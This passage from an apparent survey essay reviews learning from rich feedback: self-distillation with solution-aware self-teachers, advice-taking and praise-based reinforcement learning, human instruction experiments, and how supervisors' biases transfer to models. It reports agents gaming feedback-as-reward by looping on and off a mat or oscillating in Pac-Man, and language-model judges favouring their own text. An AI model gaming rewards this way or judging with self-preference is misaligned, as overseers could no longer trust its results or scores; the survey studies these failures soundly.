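*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case. A response is a string of bits, and a checker accepts it only if all the bits are equal. The student picks each bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds in 2 out of 1,024 attempts. The self-teacher sees the student's finished attempt and predicts that attempt's last bit at every position, so every response it writes itself is accepted. But the student's earlier bits contain no information about the last one, so averaged over attempts, the self-teacher predicts 0 and 1 equally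 often. The student already does that, and *PAST* proves that training leaves the student unchanged.

In practice, training can make the student worse. *DemoPSD* (2026) summarises an argument by Yang and colleagues that the useful part of the update dominates early in training. As the student approaches the self-teacher's average predictions, they argue, the remaining update is specific to each hidden answer, and training pushes the student to memorise links between questions and answers.

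*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested whether having a solution helps the self-teacher find mistakes, using three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. On problems that each model had failed twelve times, having the solution raised accuracy from 0–3% to 41–64%. But when the models judged whether an unfinished attempt was correct so far, they flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. A model can reach the right answer by following the supplied solution without noticing where the attempt went wrong. The test may understate what the models recognise, since it required an explicit verdict and counted unreadable replies as wrong, whereas OPSD uses token probabilities.

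Qiu and Agarwal also trained students with self-teachers that saw only the problem. Qwen3 models can write a long block of reasoning before they answer, and the largest gains came when the self-teacher used this mode and the student didn't. In that set-up, after 100 updates, the 4-billion-weight student scored 15.2 points higher when the self-teacher didn't see the solution than when it did, and the 8-billion-weight student scored 8.6 points higher. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the longer reasoning mode. When the solution was the only difference between the self-teacher and the student, however, a variant that discounts whatever the self-teacher predicts from the solution alone raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

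In self-distillation, a critique of the student's own attempt may work better than a reference solution. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared the two on Qwen3-1.7B. A larger model wrote each critique from the reference solution and the student's attempt, copying the right steps word for word and correcting the wrong ones. Accuracy reached 35.8% with these critiques, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on them, so the 5-point difference between critiques and solutions could easily be chance. The lead over GRPO may also be partly due to the reasoning mode, which both kinds of self-teacher used and the student didn't.

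The token-level examples are more convincing. When given a reference solution, the self-teacher lowered the probability of almost every token in an entirely correct answer, because the reference used different wording and a different approach. When given a critique, it raised the probability of correct steps and sharply lowered probabilities around an error.

This depended on the critic copying correct steps into its critique. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without repeating it, the tokens of that step became less likely. Kara and Ersoy think the self-teacher was partly continuing text it had already seen in its prompt. If so, some of its apparent understanding of the critique is closer to copying. When an attempt was hopeless, the critic wrote out a complete solution, and the advantages were similar to those from a reference solution.

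In their review of the field, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) rank the kinds of information a self-teacher might see by how much they presuppose the solution. They consider the bare final answer riskiest, followed by worked solutions, with plans and rubrics safer and error feedback among the safest. They warn that the evidence only partly supports this order.

### Losing the habit of doubt

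Models that reason at length often write "wait" or "maybe" before they reconsider a step. A self-teacher that has seen the solution has little need to reconsider its steps, and its student can learn not to reconsider either. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten such words appeared in the answers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They appeared an average of 182.5 times per answer when the model had no help and 8.8 times when it was shown a full solution.

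They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2% after training on those written with the solution in view. Every answer in both sets was correct, so the loss of accuracy came from how the model had reached them. The guided answers were also about a sixth as long, so it is unclear how much the hesitation itself mattered.

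Two further experiments suggest that it does matter. When Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words, even in right answers, accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), models were told to proceed without expressing doubt but were not given a solution. Training them on 800 of the resulting right answers made them worse at correcting their own mistakes and lowered their AIME scores.

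Hübotter and colleagues count shorter answers as a benefit of SDPO. In one of their chemistry examples, a model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong, while a model trained with SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens. But the chemistry set contains only six main types of question. Kim and colleagues argue that a model can stop expressing doubt on familiar questions but needs to express it on new ones.

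Training the DeepSeek model with SDPO on 14,000 varied maths problems, with full solutions as feedback, lowered its AIME accuracy by about 40% of its starting value, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Updating the self-teacher to follow the student, even slowly, made the drop larger, because a more confident student produced a more confident self-teacher. Showing only the final write-up of each solution, without the long reasoning, made the drop smaller, but the model still ended below its starting accuracy.

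## Advice, corrections and explanations in earlier reinforcement learning

The idea of teaching a program in sentences is much older than training on critiques, which requires a model that can read. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed the *advice taker*, a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. He had presented the proposal at a symposium in England in November 1958. In a report on their work at MIT, McCarthy and Minsky planned to instruct the program in both declarative and imperative sentences, so that a person could give it facts as well as commands. It would deduce the immediate consequences of whatever it was told, and its teacher would need to know little about how it worked. The advice had to be right, because deduction alone can't correct a false premise.

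### Rules that experience can overrule

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, combined advice with rewards. A person watches an agent learn and occasionally makes a suggestion in a simple programming language, such as "if an enemy is near, move away". The agent's neural network estimates each action's *utility*, the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. The system turns the suggestion into extra units in this network, which become active when its condition holds and raise the utility of the recommended action.

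Suppose an enemy is near, and the network gives a utility of 5 to approaching some food and 3 to moving away. If the rule adds 4 to the utility of moving away, the total becomes 7 and the agent prefers to move away. Training continues, and if moving away turns out to earn only about 4, the updates shrink the rule's contribution from 4 to about 1. The agent then goes back to approaching the food, although nobody has withdrawn the advice.

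Unlike an outcome reward, a rule can favour an action the agent has never tried. Later rewards can correct bad advice, a safeguard that SDPO's formula for learning from critiques lacks, but only if those rewards reflect what the designers want.

Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced statistically significant gains in reward at whatever stage of training they gave it, and that further advice produced further gains. In *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues later had a program extract rules from one task and use them as advice in a related one. Their learner could benefit even from imperfect rules.

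Writing such rules takes some programming skill. A trainer may also see that an agent did badly without knowing why, as *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) points out. Anyone who can judge the result can still press a button for "good" or "bad". This feedback is less informative than a rule, but a trainer can give it after every action.

### What people mean by "good"

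The obvious way to use such a button is to add its signal to the reward. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) built a video game to see how people would teach an ordinary reinforcement learner this way. Trainers sent rewards and punishments to a simulated robot in a kitchen.

People didn't give rewards the way the algorithm assumed. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that people used rewards to guide the robot's next action as well as to judge its last one. People also changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. They gave more positive feedback than negative, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*.

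Based on the study, Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate channel for guidance, made the robot's intentions more visible, and changed how it responded to errors. In one version, negative feedback made the robot go back to its previous state where possible.

Later researchers proposed other meanings for the button itself. An invented example shows why the choice matters. A trainer wants a robot dog to lie on a mat. She gives +2 when it steps onto the mat, −1 when it steps off, and nothing while it lies there.

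| Reading of the feedback | What +2 means | What the dog learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 points to collect | To step on and off the mat forever |
| Long-run value | The action is good, with its later effects included | To step on and stay |
| Label on the action | The action was probably the right one | To step on and stay |
| Advantage | The action was better than what the dog usually does | To step on and stay |

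If the dog treats feedback as reward, it gets 1 point for each round trip and nothing for staying still. Potential-based shaping would prevent this, but people don't give praise that way. They also prefer to give positive feedback, which makes loops that gain reward more likely.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) found the same problem in *Policy Shaping* when they trained an agent to play a small version of Pac-Man, using feedback as a reward. When feedback was infrequent or sometimes wrong, the agent could move back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost approached.

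### Praise as a forecast

Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, uses the second reading. They reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers an action's later effects before praising it, so the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback. The trainer thus does the credit assignment that the algorithm would have to do with an outcome reward. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

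Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by giving them feedback. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game, while most of the programs that learned from the game's own score had hardly begun to improve. The best score-trained program eventually cleared more than 500,000 lines, but it needed 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers stopped after about five games because they thought they couldn't teach the agent any more.

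Predictions of a trainer's feedback can be wrong when the trainer's standards change. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, constructed an example with a wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and they also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one more reward for staying, it moved forward.

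In a hypothetical case, the robot predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, and the trainer gives it 1 for staying as mild praise. Because 1 is below the prediction, TAMER lowers the prediction for staying towards 1. Once it falls below 3, the robot moves, as if staying had been punished.

### Praise as a label

Griffith and colleagues ignore the size of the feedback and count how often the trainer calls an action right or wrong. They assume that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a right one is

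C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80% and two give 94%. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses and the probability stays at 50%. The algorithm, called Advise, multiplies the action probabilities it gets from the labels by those the agent has learned from the game's rewards. The agent therefore relies on the trainer where it has little experience of its own.

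Advise was compared with adding the feedback to the reward. A score of 0 meant performing the same as an agent that gets no feedback, and a score of 1 meant earning the highest possible reward.

| Simulated trainer | Game | Feedback as reward | Feedback as label (Advise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correctly | Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Labels every action, always correctly | Frogger | 0.11 | 0.45 |
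| Labels half the actions, 80% correctly | Pac-Man | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Labels half the actions, 80% correctly | Frogger | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The trainer was a program with a list of the best actions, which fits the formula's assumptions better than a person would. The formula treats each wrong label as an independent error. If a trainer believes that a bad action is right and praises it ten times, the formula gives odds of about a million to one in favour of the action.

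### Praise that depends on the learner

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's judgment of an action depends on what the learner usually does. They asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked straight through the green squares, took an unnecessary detour around them, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and people rated its first step from −50 to 50.

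| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People praised the detour when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. This is a problem for any method that pools feedback from different stages of training. Advise, for instance, would treat early praise and later criticism of the same action as conflicting evidence about whether it is best, though both can accurately reflect the learner's progress.

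An advantage behaves much like this feedback. It is positive for an action that does better than the current policy, shrinks to zero as the policy comes to choose that action routinely, and becomes negative if the policy improves further. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore use the trainer's feedback as the advantage in the policy-gradient formula.

Their algorithm, COACH, converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. Any positive number makes the action more likely, so weak praise can't have the effect it had in TAMER. Silence leaves the policy unchanged, so trainers can stop praising a behaviour once the robot has learned it.

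With COACH, the wheeled robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and could adapt the feedback to it.

People may give feedback as rewards, labels or advantages. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can end up with a suboptimal policy under any of the three, and proved that a modified version converges for all of them. Even when it is correct to interpret praise as advantage, that interpretation doesn't cover the guidance in Thomaz and Breazeal's study, which concerned an action the robot hadn't taken yet.

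### Feedback that identifies what mattered

A numerical score for an action doesn't identify which feature of the action earned it. People can show which feature matters by physically correcting a robot. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person pushing down a robot arm that is carrying a mug too high above a table. A conventional robot treats the push as a disturbance and returns to its planned path when the person lets go.

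Their robot treats the push as evidence about its objective, a weighted sum of features such as the mug's height. It bends the rest of its planned path to follow the push, compares the features of the new path with those of the old one, and shifts its weights in favour of the new path. If the main difference is that the mug is lower, the robot gives more weight to keeping it low, so one push can change its behaviour for the rest of the task.

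In other systems, people mark the relevant part of an image. EXPAND, the method in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), combines the environment's reward with good-or-bad labels and these markings. The algorithm turns each marked image into many training examples by altering only the unmarked parts, and trains the agent to judge its actions the same way in all of them. If someone marks the car in a driving game, for example, the agent learns that a change in the sky shouldn't affect how it steers.

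Written instructions often existed already. Branavan and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, built a program that used the manual of the strategy game Civilization II. It had to learn, without labels, which sentence applied to the current position and how the words related to possible moves. The program simulated many games and used their scores, a sparse signal, to adjust how it interpreted the richer information in the manual.

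Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, used whatever feedback teachers chose to write. Their method measures the sentiment of each remark, links it to the features the remark is about, and fits a reward function to the results. Suppose a teacher writes "The blue squares are great" and "The red squares are terrible", and the program scores these as +1 and −1. The smallest feature weights that fit both scores are +1 for blue, −1 for red and 0 for square. The agent can then prefer a blue circle to a red one, although the teacher never mentioned circles.

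One learner took remarks literally, another also reasoned about why the teacher had made them, and the third was a neural network that learned to predict rewards from the text. All three learned from live human teachers.

### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe all these signals as choices. A person picks from a set of options, each corresponding to some robot behaviour, and tends to pick options whose behaviour has a higher reward.

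| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two attempts on display | The attempts themselves |
| Demonstration | Every possible attempt | The attempts themselves |
| Push | Every possible push | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might give | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |
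| "Good" or "bad" | The two words | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

The last row makes praise a comparison with expectations, which is close to COACH's reading.

If r is the true reward, the probability that the person picks option c is

P(c | r) = e^(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum over all options c′ of e^(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the person always picks the best option. The robot starts with a probability for each of several candidate rewards, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the rewards that make the person's choice more likely.

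Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two candidate reward functions. Stopping is worth 2 points more than carrying on under the first, and 2 points less under the second. With β = 1, a person would switch the robot off 88% of the time if the first were correct and 12% of the time if the second were. If the person switches it off, the probability the robot assigns to the first rises from 50% to 88%.

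A robot can also learn what a person wants from the options they passed over. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The type of feedback is informative too, because a person who uses the off switch has chosen it over a gentle push.

The robot combines different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. It can also calculate which kind would be most informative next. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were best later for refining its estimate.

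The method depends on an accurate model of the person. If someone hits the off switch by accident, the press contains no information and the robot should stay at 50%. A robot that assumes β = 1 still moves to 88%, and one that assumes β = 3 moves to 99.8%.

The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. Someone may push the mug only halfway down because they can't reach further, while the robot assumes they could have and concludes that halfway is ideal. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

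More feedback doesn't necessarily help, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. Two presses of the off switch raise the robot's confidence from 88% to 98%, even if a faulty button caused both. Real corrections are also often related, since a person may need several pushes to make one point. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that treating them as separate events loses information.

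The robot also needs a list of candidate rewards to start from, a limitation noted in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). If what the person cares about isn't on the list, the robot attributes their feedback to something that is. For instance, if someone pushes the mug away from a laptop, a robot whose list covers only height and speed could infer that they want the mug lower.

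Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, have the robot estimate how relevant each push is to its candidate objectives. If a push would be a poor way to achieve any of them, the robot learns less from it. This reduced unintended learning when people tried it with a robot arm. But the check can't catch a mistaken push that fits one of the candidates well.

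## What human learning from instruction shows

A program that learns from praise or advice depends on its designers to decide what each remark means. People interpret remarks themselves, so experiments on people can show how much a richer signal helps a learner that understands it. They also show what happens when such a learner receives a false signal.

### Fifty verdicts or one conversation

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, recruited 224 people to work in pairs. In each pair, a teacher clicked on 50 pictures of invented creatures to find out which belonged to a species. Creatures belonged if they fit a hidden rule about their features, such as having no wings. The teacher then explained the species to a student in an online chat, and both sorted 50 new creatures separately.

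The teacher therefore learned from 50 yes-or-no verdicts, while the student had only the conversation. Students were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than teachers, and the conversation took 57 seconds less than studying the examples. Some of the time saved may be due to the experiment's design, which required teachers to click on every creature.

About half of the messages about a species were general statements, such as that all its members have long whiskers. Such a statement covers even creatures the teacher has never seen, while a learner who gets only verdicts has to work out the generalisation alone.

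Students also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, a student's answers differed from their own teacher's on 11.1 of the 50 test creatures, from those of other teachers who taught the same species on 13.5, and from those of a randomly paired teacher on 19.9.

### Messages passed down a chain

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) had 80 people, arranged in ten chains of eight, play ten simple video games without telling them the rules. Each player had two lives per game, then edited the message they had received and passed it to the next player, who read it before starting.

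The first generation of players won almost 20 levels over the ten games. Each later generation won about 1.5 more than the one before, which adds up to roughly 11 extra levels by the eighth.

The researchers compared the chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, a chain and a solo player reached the same highest level after about the same total number of lives. This suggests that reading a message helped about as much as playing through the earlier attempts oneself. The comparison is rough because the solo players came from an earlier study and could restart from the last level they had reached, while each new player in a chain began at level one.

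Messages grew from a median of two sentences to six, but their length made no difference once the researchers accounted for content. Players did better after reading how the game worked, what to do in it, or general strategies such as "avoid trapping yourself". Sentences about what had happened to the writer, or what the writer didn't know, had no clear effect. These are correlations, and the language model that sorted the sentences was right about 78.5% of the time. The results still fit the earlier point that most of the bits in a critique are wording.

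### Stone tools and spoken advice

In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) taught 184 people the physical skill of striking sharp flakes from flint, as human ancestors did 2.5 million years ago. Participants learned in chains, each starting with a trained experimenter, and each learner had five minutes to learn before teaching the next. The table gives estimates for the first learner in a chain.

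| What the learner had | Hits that produced a usable flake | Total quality of flakes |
|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes to examine | 3% | 13.0 |
| A toolmaker to watch | 4% | 15.7 |
| Basic teaching, such as help with grip | 6% | 15.4 |
| Teaching with gestures | 7% | 19.8 |
| Teaching with speech | 10% | 23.6 |

The estimates are imprecise (the range for speech is 7% to 16%), but the difference between the first and last rows is clear. Watching alone added little. A demonstration includes every movement but doesn't show which ones matter, just as a corrected solution doesn't show where the original went wrong.

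The benefit of spoken teaching faded along the chains of learners. By the fifth learner, people taught with speech did about as well as people with no teaching, and the share of teachers' advice that was correct had also fallen. Advice about the flint's edge lasted longer than advice about its angle, which soon disappeared.

In the video games, knowledge grew along the chains instead. The written message probably explains much of the difference. A player who did badly could still pass on a good message, and Tessler and colleagues saw chains recover this way after one player failed. A toolmaker, by contrast, had to understand and remember the advice to pass it on.

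Spoken instruction also seems to need gestures when the skill is physical. In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) found that people taught by speech alone made worse tools than people taught by gesture, with or without speech. The teachers who spoke in Morgan's experiment could also gesture.

### When telling beats showing

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared language with demonstration directly. A learner steered a figure around a screen to collect coloured shapes, some worth a point and others worth minus one. The teacher could see the values and taught the rule behind them, either by sending messages or by playing the level while the learner watched. The rule could be as simple as "blue is good" or combine colour, shape and fill.

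Across 208 pairs, language conveyed the rules better than demonstrations did, especially when the rules were complicated. In Sumers and colleagues' regression, a learner's odds of valuing an object correctly were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstrations for the simplest rule, and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. People who learned from demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one.

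In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers saw only where the good objects were, not their colour, shape or fill. Demonstrations worked as well as before, since a teacher could still collect the right objects. Language became much less effective, because teachers had to write messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", which were useless in the next level. Even for simple rules, pairs limited to such messages scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations.

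So language helps when the teacher can name the feature that matters. A critic given only the correct final answer to a maths problem is much like the teachers who saw only locations. It can mark 28 as wrong but can't explain the borrowing error.

### False advice that survives experience

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) asked participants to choose repeatedly between options with different probabilities of reward. The researchers falsely told participants that one option had the highest chance of a reward, or the lowest. Participants kept following this advice even though their own results contradicted it. The false advice worsened only choices that involved that option, and the effect persisted in a test after training.

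They considered two explanations based on the striatum (a brain region that learns from rewards) and the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, which hold the instruction.

- **Override:** the striatum learns the true payoffs, but the instruction overrules it when the person chooses.
- **Bias:** the instruction changes what the striatum learns, by amplifying results that agree with it and shrinking results that don't.

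An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the recommended option pays off 30% of the time and the alternative 70%. Under the override explanation, the person's learned value for the recommended option settles at 30%, and they would choose well if they stopped believing the advice. Under the bias explanation, suppose that each success with the recommended option counts three times as much as normal and each failure a third as much. The learned value then settles at

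(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 / 3) = 0.79

The person would rate the worse option above the better one, and no amount of further experience would change that.

The model that best fitted people's choices supports the bias explanation. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) interprets earlier computational and brain-imaging results the same way. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds causal evidence that the prefrontal cortex is involved, because people took longer to unlearn false instructions when they received electrical stimulation to that region.

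True instructions also have a drawback. In *How instructed knowledge modulates the neural systems of reward learning* (2011), people who knew the real probabilities chose better, but several of their brain regions responded less to feedback. This weaker response does harm only when the payoffs change.

In a study of rule-governed behaviour, Shimoff, Catania and Matthews (1981) rewarded students for pressing a key slowly. They told some students to press slowly and let others learn this from the payoffs. When the researchers dropped the requirement, students who had learned from the payoffs usually sped up, but instructed students often kept pressing slowly. This may be partly because people who follow a rule faithfully seldom do anything that would show them it no longer applies.

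People don't always stick to what they are told. Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) gave some people a description of their options, some only experience of the results, and some both. Those with both chose almost exactly like those with only experience. This experiment differs from Doll's in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. It may matter that Doll's false advice recommended an option, while Lejarraga and Gonzalez only described the odds.

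### Feedback in schools and at work

Laboratory tasks with one clear rule may make verbal feedback look more effective than it usually is. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their performance and people who didn't. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, which would put the average person with feedback ahead of about 66% of those without it, but it lowered performance in over a third of the comparisons. Kluger and DeNisi explain this by arguing that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self, as praise and threats to self-esteem can.

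*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 education studies and found a similar average effect, 0.48. The effect depended heavily on the content of the feedback. Rewards and punishments averaged 0.24, while feedback rich in information, which also covers how the student went about the task, averaged 0.99. Most of this comparison is between studies with different students and tests, so content may not explain the whole difference.

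The ranking matches the experiments on critiques, where models learned more from detailed comments than from verdicts alone. The share of failures is harder to apply to models. Nothing in a policy-gradient update corresponds to a student giving up because a comment hurt, so if critiques harm a model, it must be for other reasons, such as errors in the critiques.

### Interpreting, doubting and asking

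A person who hears "check your borrowing" has to interpret the remark, may doubt it, and can ask what it means. Training methods reproduce some of these abilities better than others.

| Training method | Interpreting | Doubting | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards, step scores, rubric totals | None: the formula fixes what a number does | None | None |
| Supervised training on a corrected solution | None: the model copies the text | None | None |
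| Predicting the critique | Little: the model learns to write the critic's words | None for the critique itself | None |
| Training on revisions | Yes, while the model revises | Partial: a checker penalises bad revisions | None |
| Self-distillation with a critique (SDPO) | Yes, when the self-teacher rereads the answer | Partial: an unconvincing critique changes few probabilities | None |
| Inferring a reward from a person's choices | Yes, using the designers' model of the person | Yes: the method allows for human error | Partial: the robot can choose which kind of feedback to request |

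*Interpreting* is the part of human learning from instruction with the closest counterpart in language models, since a model can use what it has already learned to interpret a critique. With a numerical reward, the designers choose a single interpretation that applies to every case.

*Doubting* is weaker in training than in people, though people also doubt less than one might expect. Chopra's students reproduced their teachers' errors, and Doll's participants trusted advice over their own results. But people do adjust when they have a reason to. *Adaptive behaviour and feedback processing integrate experience and instruction in reinforcement learning* (Schiffer, Siletti and colleagues, 2017) found that telling people how reliable their feedback was, or how often the environment changed, altered how informative they took the feedback to be. GRPO makes no such adjustment unless the trainer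 intervenes, so it treats a reward from a careless judge exactly like one from a careful judge.

In one respect, a trained model may drop bad advice more easily than a person, because reinforcement learning gives full weight to rewards that contradict the advice, as it did in Maclin and Shavlik's system. This helps only if the model still tries actions other than those advised.

Asking the teacher questions has no real counterpart in the language-model methods, where the critic comments on a finished attempt and the model can't reply that it doesn't understand. In Chopra and colleagues' chats, 63% of the messages about a species came in the exchange that followed the teacher's opening explanation. The experiment had no one-way version for comparison, so it can't show how much those exchanges helped. Sumers and colleagues allowed only one-way messages and list this as a limitation, because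 it kept learners from clearing up misunderstandings.

The robots of Jeon and colleagues can choose which kind of feedback to request, but that is different from asking what an earlier remark meant. Asking questions also can't correct a mistake that the teacher believes, so even a model that could ask would still learn the mistake if the teacher explained it well.

People can also revise what they have learned when told that it no longer holds. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016), participants learned which of two signals came before something unpleasant. When the researchers told them that the signals had switched, responses in the striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex reversed before any new experience, but responses in the amygdala did not. Advice in a model's prompt can be withdrawn just as quickly, but once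 training has moved a critique's content into the weights, undoing a bad lesson takes more training.

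## How a supervisor's systematic errors pass into the model

The students in Chopra and colleagues' experiment picked up their teachers' mistakes from a short conversation. A trained model can also pick up its supervisor's mistakes, because collecting more feedback from one supervisor brings in more of them. How much harm these mistakes do depends mostly on whether they are random.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

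In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if, among answers with the same true score, it doesn't depend on the question or the answer, and *systematic* if it depends on either. For example, a judge that misreads one criterion in ten by chance makes random errors, while a judge that favours long answers makes systematic ones.

Suppose a judge marks an answer on ten criteria, and the score is the share it marks as met. If the judge flips each mark with a probability of 10%, the error in one mark has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the score has a standard error of 0.3 / √10, or about 0.095. Averaging over a hundred answers reduces this to about 0.0095. Now suppose the judge also adds 0.05 to the score of every long answer. Averaging over long answers doesn't reduce this bonus, because it is the same for each one. The random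 error is typically about twice the size of the bonus on one long answer, but only about a fifth of its size when averaged over a hundred.

Random flips do have one lasting effect, which is to shrink the differences between answers. An answer that meets nine of the ten criteria scores 0.82 on average and one that meets five scores 0.50, so a true gap of 0.4 becomes 0.32. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the general factor for right-or-wrong scores:

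J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

In the example, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. While J is positive, better answers still score higher on average, so training should still improve the model, but more slowly. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the trainer reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of maths problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so J alone doesn't predict the result for every model.

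If every answer to a prompt receives the same bonus, GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average reward. Yang and colleagues rely on a similar fact in their work on rubric dropout. A fixed bias shifts a judge's whole score curve by a constant, so they look for a widening gap between two judges. A bias affects training when it differs between answers to the same prompt, as a preference for length does.

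Denser feedback reduces only the random part of a supervisor's error. Suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally good, but half are long and get the 0.05 bonus. With ten criteria, the long answers' average advantage in a large group is about +0.25, because random errors cause most of the spread in scores. With forty criteria, the random error halves and the average advantage rises to +0.47, because the same bonus now accounts for more of the spread.

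Counting the bits in a supervisor's feedback doesn't reveal systematic errors. A judge that consistently marked ten matters of personal taste could send ten bits per answer, none of them about whether the answer was right. Xu and colleagues therefore assume unbiased feedback in proving their guarantees for language feedback.

### The argument in four premises

The case that denser feedback passes on more of the supervisor runs as follows.

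1. The supervisor has biases that stay the same from one answer to the next.
2. The feedback expresses those biases, and more detailed feedback can express more of them.
3. Training can find behaviour that the biases favour.
4. Nothing else in training opposes that behaviour.

If all four conditions hold, the model learns the supervisor's biases along with the task. A critic who comments on every sentence can have opinions on tone, layout, method and caution, while a program that compares a number with a known answer evaluates none of these.

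### Judges favour text like their own

Researchers have repeatedly found that language-model judges favor their own writing. Because a judge might also rate its own answers highly when they are good, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark the criterion as met if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

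*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank that same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and favoured answers from its own model family about as much. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so they evidently favour their own text even without a label. Removing the rubric also made little difference, and the preference persisted in seven of the eight judges.

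In GRPO, this preference can affect training only through differences between the policy's answers, for instance if some read more like the judge's own prose.

### From the supervisor into the model

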